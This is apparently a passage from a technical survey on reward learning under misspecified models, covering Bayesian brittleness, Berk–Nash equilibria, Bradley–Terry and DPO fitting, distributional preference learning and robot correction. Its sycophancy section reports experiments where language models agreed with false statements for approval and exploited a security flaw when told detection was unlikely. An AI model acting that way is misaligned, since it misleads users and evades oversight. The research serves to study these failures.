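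A model that is almost exactly right for nearly all outcomes can still give a badly wrong estimate. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) gives the example of estimating the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single observation near 0.5. The first model is a family of distributions whose means range from near 0 to near 1, and its estimate is about 0.5. The second model is the same except in a tiny interval around 0.5, where every distribution has its density cut to about a billionth unless its mean is very close to 1. The observation falls in that interval, so the distributions with means very close to 1 explain it best, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

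This resembles Hong and colleagues' hypothetical person whose quirks match the recorded actions, and it is open to the same objection, that the gap is exactly where the data happen to fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis is always a search for the model that does the most damage given the data, and that the number of such models grows with the number of observations. They also note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin toss.

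### Posteriors that do not settle

If two candidates are equally close to the truth, neither gains a steady lead. Grünwald and van Ommen consider two candidates that give A a probability of 20 percent and 80 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the second candidate by four, and each choice of B divides them by four. If A leads by 55 to 45 after 100 choices, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, has a probability of 37 percent. Over 10,000 choices the odds return to even about 80 times on average, and between returns the posterior can put almost all its weight on either candidate.

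An equal mixture of the two candidates predicts 50 percent, which is exactly right, although both candidates are wrong. A posterior that stays spread over several bad candidates can therefore predict better than the best single candidate. Adding every prediction between 20 and 80 percent to the class would also solve the problem here. Making a class continuous doesn't always help, though, because the class can still lack the averages of its members' predictions.

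Grünwald and van Ommen built a regression problem in which this fails badly. The task is to predict $Y$ from up to 50 inputs, only four of which matter. The candidates are linear models of increasing size, and all of them assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. In fact, a coin toss determines whether each data point is an ordinary noisy one or has $Y$ and all its inputs equal to zero. These easy points lie exactly on the correct line. The model with the four relevant inputs is in the class, has substantial prior probability and is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

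The posterior nevertheless favoured models with far more inputs, and its average squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model. It recovered with more data, but needed much more when the largest model had 100 inputs than when it had 50. When the noise really was equal everywhere, the extra models did no harm.

The failure came from mixing many overfitted models. The mixture predicted the easy points with very little uncertainty, and it gained more log-likelihood there than it lost at the noisy points, where its average prediction was wrong. It had a higher likelihood than the best single model, even though the individual models in it were poor. A reward-learning method that draws one reward from such a posterior would therefore optimise a poor one.

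The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$\text{posterior}(\theta) \;\propto\; \text{prior}(\theta)\,\times\,\text{likelihood}(\theta)^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries a range of values for $\eta$. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the average log-loss of individual candidates, drawn from the current posterior, in predicting the next point. It then selects the value with the lowest total. Because the loss is averaged over individual candidates, a mixture of bad candidates scores badly even if their combined prediction is good. In a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose $\eta \approx 0.4$ and predicted well. Choosing $\eta$ by the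 usual Bayesian criterion failed because that criterion scores the combined prediction.

These experiments show a delay rather than a permanent failure, because the posterior recovers when the number of models is finite. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with infinitely many models, but their regression experiments only suggest this. Grünwald and Langford had proved such a permanent failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen also call their own data "very 'evilly chosen'", and the effect shrank when the easy points had a little noise too. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem still holds, but its conditions are stricter than those that suffice for a correct model, and Grünwald and van Ommen's example suggests they can fail in ordinary problems.

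Lowering the learning rate also can't add a missing candidate. In the 60 percent example, setting $\eta = 0.4$ cuts the expected log-odds after 100 choices from 8.5 to 3.4, or odds of about 29 to 1. These odds are less extreme, but they still favor the false candidate that predicts 50 percent.

### When the learner's behaviour produces the data

So far the situations in the data have come from a fixed distribution. A learner that acts on its beliefs changes that distribution, and so changes which candidate fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a steady state for this case. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner acts optimally given its beliefs, and it assigns all its probability to the candidates closest in KL divergence to the data that its behaviour produces.

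One of their examples is a monopolist who doesn't know the demand curve and assumes it is a straight line. Suppose a seller with no costs sells $12 - 2p$ units on average at price $p$, but is sure that each extra dollar loses only one sale. The seller believes that sales are $a - p$, estimates $a$ from experience, and therefore thinks the best price is $a/2$. At a price of 4 the seller sells 4 units on average, concludes that $a = 8$, and keeps the price at 4. Revenue is 16, but a price of 3 would bring in 18. The seller expects only 15 at that price and has no reason to try it, because average sales at the current price match the model.

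Experimenting doesn't necessarily help. If the seller charges 2 in a random tenth of periods and fits $a$ to all the data, the usual price settles at about 4.07, slightly further from the best one. The data now contradict the model, which predicts about 6 sales at a price of 2, while the seller makes 8. But the seller can only adjust $a$, and the error is in the slope. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this differs from earlier work, where learners hold false beliefs because they never try the alternatives. With a misspecified model, beliefs can stay wrong and keep depending on the learner's actions even if the learner never stops experimenting.

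Their main result is that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The converse is false, because some equilibria can't be reached from any reasonable starting belief. Learners can still reach them if they consider only immediate payoffs and make small mistakes that fade over time. Behaviour may never converge. For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a developer repeatedly fits a single weight on length to comparisons of the current policy's answers. When the answers are about 200 words long, the weight is positive, so training lengthens them. Once they reach 400 words, the weight turns negative and training shortens them again.

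### An application to language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their model agent can agree with a user's mistake, which wins approval with probability $p_S$, or correct it, which wins approval with probability $p_H$. The agent believes that the two probabilities add up to 1: if agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$, correction does so with probability $1 - \theta$. When the agent agrees a share $\pi_S$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

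$$\theta^* = \pi_S\, p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1 - p_H),$$

and the agent prefers to agree whenever $\theta^* > 0.5$.

Suppose correction wins approval 90 percent of the time and agreement 70 percent. An agent that always agrees sees 70 percent approval, infers that correction would get only 30 percent, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 90 percent approval and goes on correcting. Both habits are equilibria, and agreement sustains itself once the agent agrees more than two thirds of the time. If the approval rates are instead 40 percent for correction and 30 percent for agreement, the agent infers from either action that the other would do better, so it alternates. Xu and colleagues prove that correction is the only behaviour that can persist exactly when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$, where $p_H$ and $p_S$ are the approval rates for correction and agreement. An agent that knew both rates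 would choose correction whenever $p_H > p_S$.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the belief that the two approval rates add up to 1. Xu and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that language models have this belief. An agent that estimated the two rates separately and tried both actions often enough would learn to correct users in the first example.

In their main experiment, six language models repeatedly chose whether to agree with a false statement, and a simulated user approved or disapproved at preset rates. The models behaved roughly as predicted. They were almost always honest when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$, varied from run to run when both rates were high, and switched most often when both were low. However, the models' weights stayed fixed, and each model just saw its last 10 choices and scores in the prompt. Repeating whatever won approval and switching after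 disapproval would produce much the same pattern without any belief about how the two rates are related. A model that had agreed 10 times in a row would also have no recent evidence of how the user responds to correction, so it could get stuck even if it modeled approval correctly.

In a second experiment, models could honestly report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if detected. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of detection is below 45 percent. Models told that the risk was below 10 percent, and that they should rarely change that estimate, kept exploiting even as detection became certain. Models told that it was above 90 percent almost never exploited, even when the risk was zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs, not the actual risk, determine whether it is safe. But the prompts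 dictated those beliefs, so the experiment mainly shows that the models followed instructions. A more direct test of the theory would train a model on feedback about agreement alone, then check whether the approval it expects for correction moves in the opposite direction.

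## Fitting to comparisons: reward models and DPO

Language models mostly learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so these pairs determine which candidate reward function fits best. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry fitting minimises the KL divergence between people's choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. When no candidate reproduces all the probabilities, these weights affect which one fits best, as with any misspecified model.

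### Labels that depend on something the model can't see

A reward model's input doesn't include who judged an answer or which instructions they followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Students from these families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

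Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A by 1 unit, 40 percent prefer answer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. On average B is better by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ units. But people choose A 60 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model matches this with

$$\hat r(A) - \hat r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

If the majority preferred A by 10 and the minority preferred B by 1, the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

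The people in this example always choose the option they prefer. If each of them instead followed their own Bradley–Terry model, those who prefer A by 1 would choose it only 73 percent of the time. A's overall share would fall to 44 percent, and the fitted reward would be 0.25 higher for B than for A. Noisy choices carry information about how strongly people feel, but only when some of them are close to indifferent. If the majority preferred A by 3, they would choose it 95 percent of the time and the fitted reward would again be higher for A, although B would still be better on average.

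### The fit as a voting rule

With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The theorem assumes that the data compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score. At the best fit, no change to a single score can raise the likelihood, so for every answer $a$

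$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big),$$

if we let an answer beat itself half the time. The left side is proportional to the Borda count of $a$, and the right side increases with $\hat r(a)$, so a higher count means a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that RLHF inherits odd properties that voting theorists have long known in Borda count. It can pass over an answer that beats every other answer head to head, and adding an irrelevant alternative can change the winner. Suppose three of five people rank three answers B, R, G from best to worst, and the other two rank them R, G, B. With only B and R in the data, the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.41. When G is added, B beats each rival 60 percent of the time, while R beats B 40 percent of the time and G every time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the fit now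 puts R ahead of B by 0.31, though nobody's preference between them has changed.

This also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the two supporters of R really think G is the worst answer, honest labels would make B win. They can make R win by claiming to prefer G to B.

Hidden context can be harmless if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's reward. Under mild conditions, the fit then ranks answers by their average reward. A labeller's passing errors of judgement might behave like this. Income in the Pell Grant example doesn't, because it affects how people value that answer much more than how they value other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that underweighting strong preferences can be a safeguard, since it may be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

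### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer and predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it need not shrink as data grow.

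Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves receives no label showing which criterion applied. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

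| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Reward levels, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since scoring answers by the mean did worse than the standard model. The improvement came from scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. The method also detected that the labels mixed two criteria. In the mean-and-spread version, the answer accounted for 89 percent of the variance in reward with helpfulness labels and 77 percent with harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent with both kinds of label.

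The experiment scored fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a policy. Scoring by the bottom of the range also penalises every answer that divides people, which would probably include the one about the Pell Grant. The method can detect disagreement, but because of the impossibility theorem it can't learn which side has more at stake. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a related result that identifying the different types of labeller in a population requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices.

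### How much one reward for everyone can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the loss when people do have Bradley–Terry noise. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses according to those utilities multiplied by $\beta$. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, for the worst possible population. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

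$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 10$ this is about 5, so for any method there is a population that gets only about a fifth of the utility it could have had.

RLHF and DPO do worse. Their distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ when nothing ties the policy to a reference policy, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when KL divergence from the reference policy is limited. If the answers in each comparison are sampled in a correlated way, their distortion can't be bounded in terms of $\beta$.

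Nash learning from human feedback achieves a distortion of about $\beta/2$ in all these settings. It treats alignment as a game between two policies and looks for one that no rival within the KL limit beats on average:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_1,\, y_2 \sim \pi_2}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\big].$$

When three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, and the KL limit allows it, the Nash learning solution gives each answer a third of the probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always gives the answer with the highest Borda count can't represent a group with no consensus. But Nash learning uses the same comparisons as RLHF, so if 60 percent of people always choose A, it would also choose A. Its advantage is a better worst-case guarantee, but worst-case bounds don't show how large the loss is for real users.

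### Preferences that no scores can reproduce

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry rule that log odds add up to zero around every loop. The measure, called the "triangle-curl" $\mathcal{I}$, is the average squared sum of log odds around a loop of three randomly drawn answers. A large enough network can bring its expected log loss to within about $\mathcal{I}/24$ of the lowest possible. If the real and predicted probabilities all stay at least $\delta$ away from 0 and 1, this gap can't fall below $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$, however large the network.

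In the earlier cycle of three answers, where each beats the next by two to one, the log odds sum to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. If we draw three answers at random with repeats allowed, the probability that all three are different is 2/9, so $\mathcal{I} \approx 0.96$. By the theorem, the smallest excess loss is between 0.018 and 0.040 nats. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and has an excess loss of 0.038 nats.

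Excess loss doesn't always mean wrong rankings. Wills and colleagues also bound the drop in accuracy, but only loosely. Under their bound, an excess of 0.02 nats could in principle lower accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

To show that preferences are really inconsistent, a study has to rule out noise. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used language models to judge long answers and found cycles (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A) in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so these rates could come from noisy choices between answers of similar quality.

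*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rules out that explanation for the models it tested. If each answer has one fixed reward and the noise is independent and identically distributed, then someone who tends to choose A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. On every dataset, the models broke this rule significantly more than noise could explain. The result isn't evidence about people, but it matters for reward learning because developers often use language models to label comparisons.

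Some developers change the data to fit the scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic preferences, and corrects or gives less weight to labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model. The resulting labels agreed with human checks on 84 percent of subjective comparisons, compared with 76 percent for human labelling alone. This is sensible when cycles are mistakes, but it also removes cycles that reflect real preferences.

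The alternative is a model that represents answers as vectors. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), such a model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did poorly. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the experiment is better evidence that the model can represent cycles than that it can predict new ones.

### The reward inside a DPO policy

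The derivation of DPO starts from the RLHF objective, in which $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. (Papers on DPO usually write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the maximum is at

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

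$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has an implicit reward $r_\pi(x,y) = \lambda \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. With $\lambda = 10$, for example, an answer that is 10 percent more likely than under the reference policy has an implicit reward of 0.95. DPO puts this reward into the usual loss,

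$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y^w) - r_\pi(x,y^l)\big),$$

and adjusts the policy directly.

The formula for $\pi^*$ fails if the policy can't represent every distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, far more than any model has parameters. Changing one parameter shifts the probabilities of many answers. The rewards that a policy with $d$ parameters can express form a surface with at most $d$ dimensions, inside a space with one dimension for every pair of prompt and answer.

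Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward lies off this surface. With unlimited data, it picks

$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ ranges over the rewards the policy can express and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare the two answers. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the surface, and the comparison counts determine where it lands. The result assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward, so the limits of the policy are the only fault.

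### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can fail, using an example with one prompt and three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$. It gives the answers scores of $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, so their probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and making answer 1 more likely always makes answer 2 less likely. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each answer starts with a probability of one third and the mean true reward is 2.

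Suppose almost all the data compare answers 1 and 3. The true difference in reward between them is 1, and the implicit difference is $\lambda\theta$. With $\lambda = 10$, DPO matches the data by setting $\theta \approx 0.1$. The probability of answer 2, the best one, falls from 33.3 to 30.1 percent. The mean true reward is now

$$\frac{2e^{0.1} + 3e^{-0.1} + 1}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1} + 1} \approx 1.97.$$

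Training has made the policy worse than the one it started from, although the data are clean and unlimited and the optimisation is exact. Other mixes of comparisons would have improved it:

| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | Probability of answer 2 | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all between 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 30.1% | 1.97 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.04 | 34.8% | 2.01 |
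| Almost all between 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 35.0% | 2.02 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, $\theta$ turns positive once comparisons of answers 1 and 3 exceed about 65 percent of the data. The failure occurs even though the reference policy gives each answer a one-in-three chance, so giving every answer a reasonable chance doesn't prevent it.

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the general analysis assumes a large $\lambda$, which keeps the policy near its starting point. A real language model usually has more parameters than its dataset has comparisons, so it may be able to match every training label. The projection result then matters for comparisons outside the dataset.

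### What two-stage RLHF does differently

Because two-stage RLHF has a separate reward model, it doesn't matter which comparisons were common as long as that model is right. In the example, the mean reward falls at a rate of $1/3$ as $\theta$ rises from 0, so RLHF lowers $\theta$ until the increase in the KL penalty would outweigh any further gain, at about −0.05. The mean true reward can't end up below that of the reference policy, because keeping the reference policy is always possible and incurs no penalty.

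This advantage depends on the reward model. Suppose it has the same limits as the policy and can only give the answers rewards of $t$, $-t$ and 0. If it is fitted mostly to comparisons of answers 1 and 3, it learns $t \approx 1$, and optimising that reward sets $\theta$ to 0.1, exactly as DPO does. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves the general pattern for unlimited data and exact optimisation, judging each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

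| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class lacks it | RLHF does at least as well | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

An online version of DPO collects new comparisons of the current policy's answers. It can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model class and the policy class have the same limits. When only the policy class is limited, in some cases it can't match RLHF.

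Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be misspecified. A reward model only has to score finished answers, but a language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of its first token has to reflect the reward of every possible continuation and that continuation's probability under the reference policy. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In a two-token task whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, they prove that with $n$ comparisons a reward model's squared error can shrink like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks only like $d/n$.

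The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with a reward model trained for harmlessness as the true reward. As predicted, RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when most of the learned reward model's layers were frozen. In the first case, RLHF used the true reward, which isolates the effect of a limited policy, but developers don't have the true reward in practice.

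### Adding freedom to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. Near the reference policy, some changes to the reward have no effect on the policy that RLHF would choose. In the three-answer example, $\theta$ moves probability between answers 1 and 2 and hardly affects answer 3, so adding the same amount to the rewards of answers 1 and 2 makes no difference. The true reward splits into a part the policy can express and a part that RLHF ignores:

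$$(2, 3, 1) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (2.5,\, 2.5,\, 1).$$

AuxDPO learns both parts together. The first part gives $\lambda\theta = -0.5$, so $\theta = -0.05$, which is the value RLHF gives. The extra numbers account for the comparisons of answers 1 and 3 that skewed DPO's result. The comparison of answers 1 and 2 determines $\theta$, however rare it is in the data. If the data never included a comparison of answer 2 with answer 1 or 3, AuxDPO couldn't determine $\theta$ either.

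For a language model, AuxDPO adds one auxiliary number $\delta$ for each answer in the dataset. The loss compares $r_\pi + \delta$ for the two answers, and a penalty discourages any $\delta$ that would change RLHF's choice of policy:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n}\delta_j\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_j)\Big\|^2.$$

These gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a large $\lambda$, the method recovers RLHF's policy to within any chosen error.

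In practice, if the model has more parameters than the dataset has answers, the gradients may be linearly independent. The penalty is then zero only if every $\delta$ is zero, so AuxDPO with a strict penalty would become ordinary DPO. Any extra freedom would come from a weak enough penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The measured gains are still large. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on other tasks. On RewardBench 2, which checks whether a model favours the better of two answers, DPO improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 14 percent over the base model, and AuxDPO improved it by 32 percent. For the smallest model, Qwen3, DPO lowered accuracy by 8 percent and AuxDPO raised it by 18 percent. When Llama 3.1 wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, it got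 25 percent right before training, 27 percent after DPO and 39 percent after AuxDPO.

AuxDPO beat the other DPO variants in every test except one, on MMLU-Pro with a 1-billion-parameter model. The reported comparisons don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't test the theorem's guarantee that AuxDPO matches it.

### Guarantees that keep part of the assumption

Several recent methods drop one standard assumption and keep another. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) replaces the logistic curve with an unknown function that relates the difference in reward to the chance of choosing the better answer, and the method still converges to the optimal policy. But the theory assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, an assumption that fails in Gopalan and colleagues' example.

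*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds ratings that estimate how much better the chosen answer is. Comparisons reveal little about the size of large differences, because a person who prefers an answer by 5 units already chooses it 99.3 percent of the time. In known guarantees for comparisons alone, the error grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The method avoids this growth when the ratings are accurate. Ratings could also help with hidden context, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the average. Viano and colleagues likewise assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward.

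*Mind the Gap* (2026) doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. Its guarantees include extra terms for the error that remains when no candidate fits the preferences, so they weaken as the fit worsens. The analysis still assumes one global scoring function, which can't represent cyclic preferences.

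## Checking whether any candidate fits, and responding to correction

Fitting selects the best candidate in the class even if it explains the person's behavior badly, and a Bayesian learner can become nearly certain of that candidate. Detecting that no candidate fits requires a separate check. Bobu and colleagues base one on $\beta$, the number in the Boltzmann model that describes how consistently a person takes the better actions. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it and treat a low value under every candidate as a sign that the class is missing something.

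### Apparent randomness as a warning

Suppose a person demonstrates a path $\xi$, and a candidate with weights $\theta$ gives that path a total reward of $r_\theta(\xi)$. The robot keeps a belief $b$ over pairs of $\theta$ and $\beta$ and updates it after each demonstration:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r_\theta(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta\, r_\theta(\xi')}}, \qquad b'(\theta,\beta) = \frac{P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta)\, b(\theta,\beta)}{\sum_{\theta',\beta'} P(\xi \mid \theta',\beta')\, b(\theta',\beta')}.$$

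All the weight vectors have length 1, because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would leave every prediction unchanged. The robot raises a flag if the most probable $\beta$ is below a preset threshold for every $\theta$.

For example, suppose the kitchen robot's only feature is distance from the laptop, and its owner chooses between 20 pairs of paths. In each pair, one path is a unit farther from the laptop. An owner who wants the cup away from the laptop might choose the farther path 19 times, and the best estimate of $\beta$ is then $\log 19 \approx 2.9$. If height is unrelated to laptop distance, an owner who cares only about height might choose the farther path 11 times. The best estimate of $\beta$ is then $\log(11/9) \approx 0.2$ for "stay away from the laptop" and 0 for "stay close to it", so the robot raises the flag.

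The check fails if the two features are correlated, as in the kitchen with the laptop on its shelf. If the farther path is also the lower one in 19 of the 20 pairs, the robot becomes confident that the owner wants the cup away from the laptop. The check can also raise false alarms. A careless owner who wants the cup away from the laptop, but picks the farther path only 11 times, looks just like one with an unknown goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing reward from a wrong human model. With a flexible model class, a missing value can also look like slight noise, which they consider the method's biggest limitation.

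After a flag, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or it can disregard the input. Disregarding it happens almost automatically, because when $\beta$ is close to 0, every $\theta$ predicts nearly the same behaviour, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's belief about $\theta$.

### Demonstrations and pushes on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a 7-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's features were efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high $\beta$ on the correct weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, $\beta$ was low for all the weights.

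When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot then inferred, with a high $\beta$, that they cared about the laptop. The method also had trouble with a feature the robot did have. To stay as close to the table as possible, the arm should lower the cup to table height immediately and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together identified the correct weights.

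Pushing the arm while it moves requires a faster method. For each push $u$, the robot works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the path's features by the same amount, and estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight the person puts on saving effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so $\hat\beta$ is high. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup wastes effort, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the person probably wanted something else. If $\theta$ holds the penalties on the features $\Phi$, the robot then sets

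$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\text{pushed path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $p$ is the estimated probability that a feature in the class explains the push. Earlier methods in effect set $p = 1$. To calibrate $p$, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from another 12 people, whom they had told what to correct. Pushes that a known feature explained had significantly higher values of $\hat\beta$.

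In the final study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant tried the new method and the one with $p = 1$, without knowing how they worked. When the robot lacked the feature, the new method produced paths whose features were significantly closer to those of the desired path ($p$-value 0.001). The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature ($p$-value 0.9991).

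Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method ($p = 0.0046$), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is expected, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it the right one. With only 12 participants, the study also can't show that the new method has no downside when the class is complete.

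### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects that it is missing a feature can ask a person to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) introduces a type of input for this, called a feature trace, in which the person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For instance, to teach the robot about the laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm above it and moves the arm away.

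A neural network then learns a number $\phi(s)$ for each state $s$. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the training loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. The loss encourages $\phi$ to fall steadily along each trace, and to have similar values at the start of every trace and at the end of every trace. The robot adds $\phi$ to its features and learns a weight for it from corrections as before. In experiments with a 7-joint arm and a simulated user study, this method needed less data and generalised better than using a deep network to learn a whole reward from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to demonstrations, where the person teaches the features one at a time and then shows how to combine them.

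Feature traces aren't always the best use of a person's time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared them with a method that has no preset features. When a simulated person gave 10 traces for each missing feature, the method without preset features did better, whether one feature or all of them were missing.

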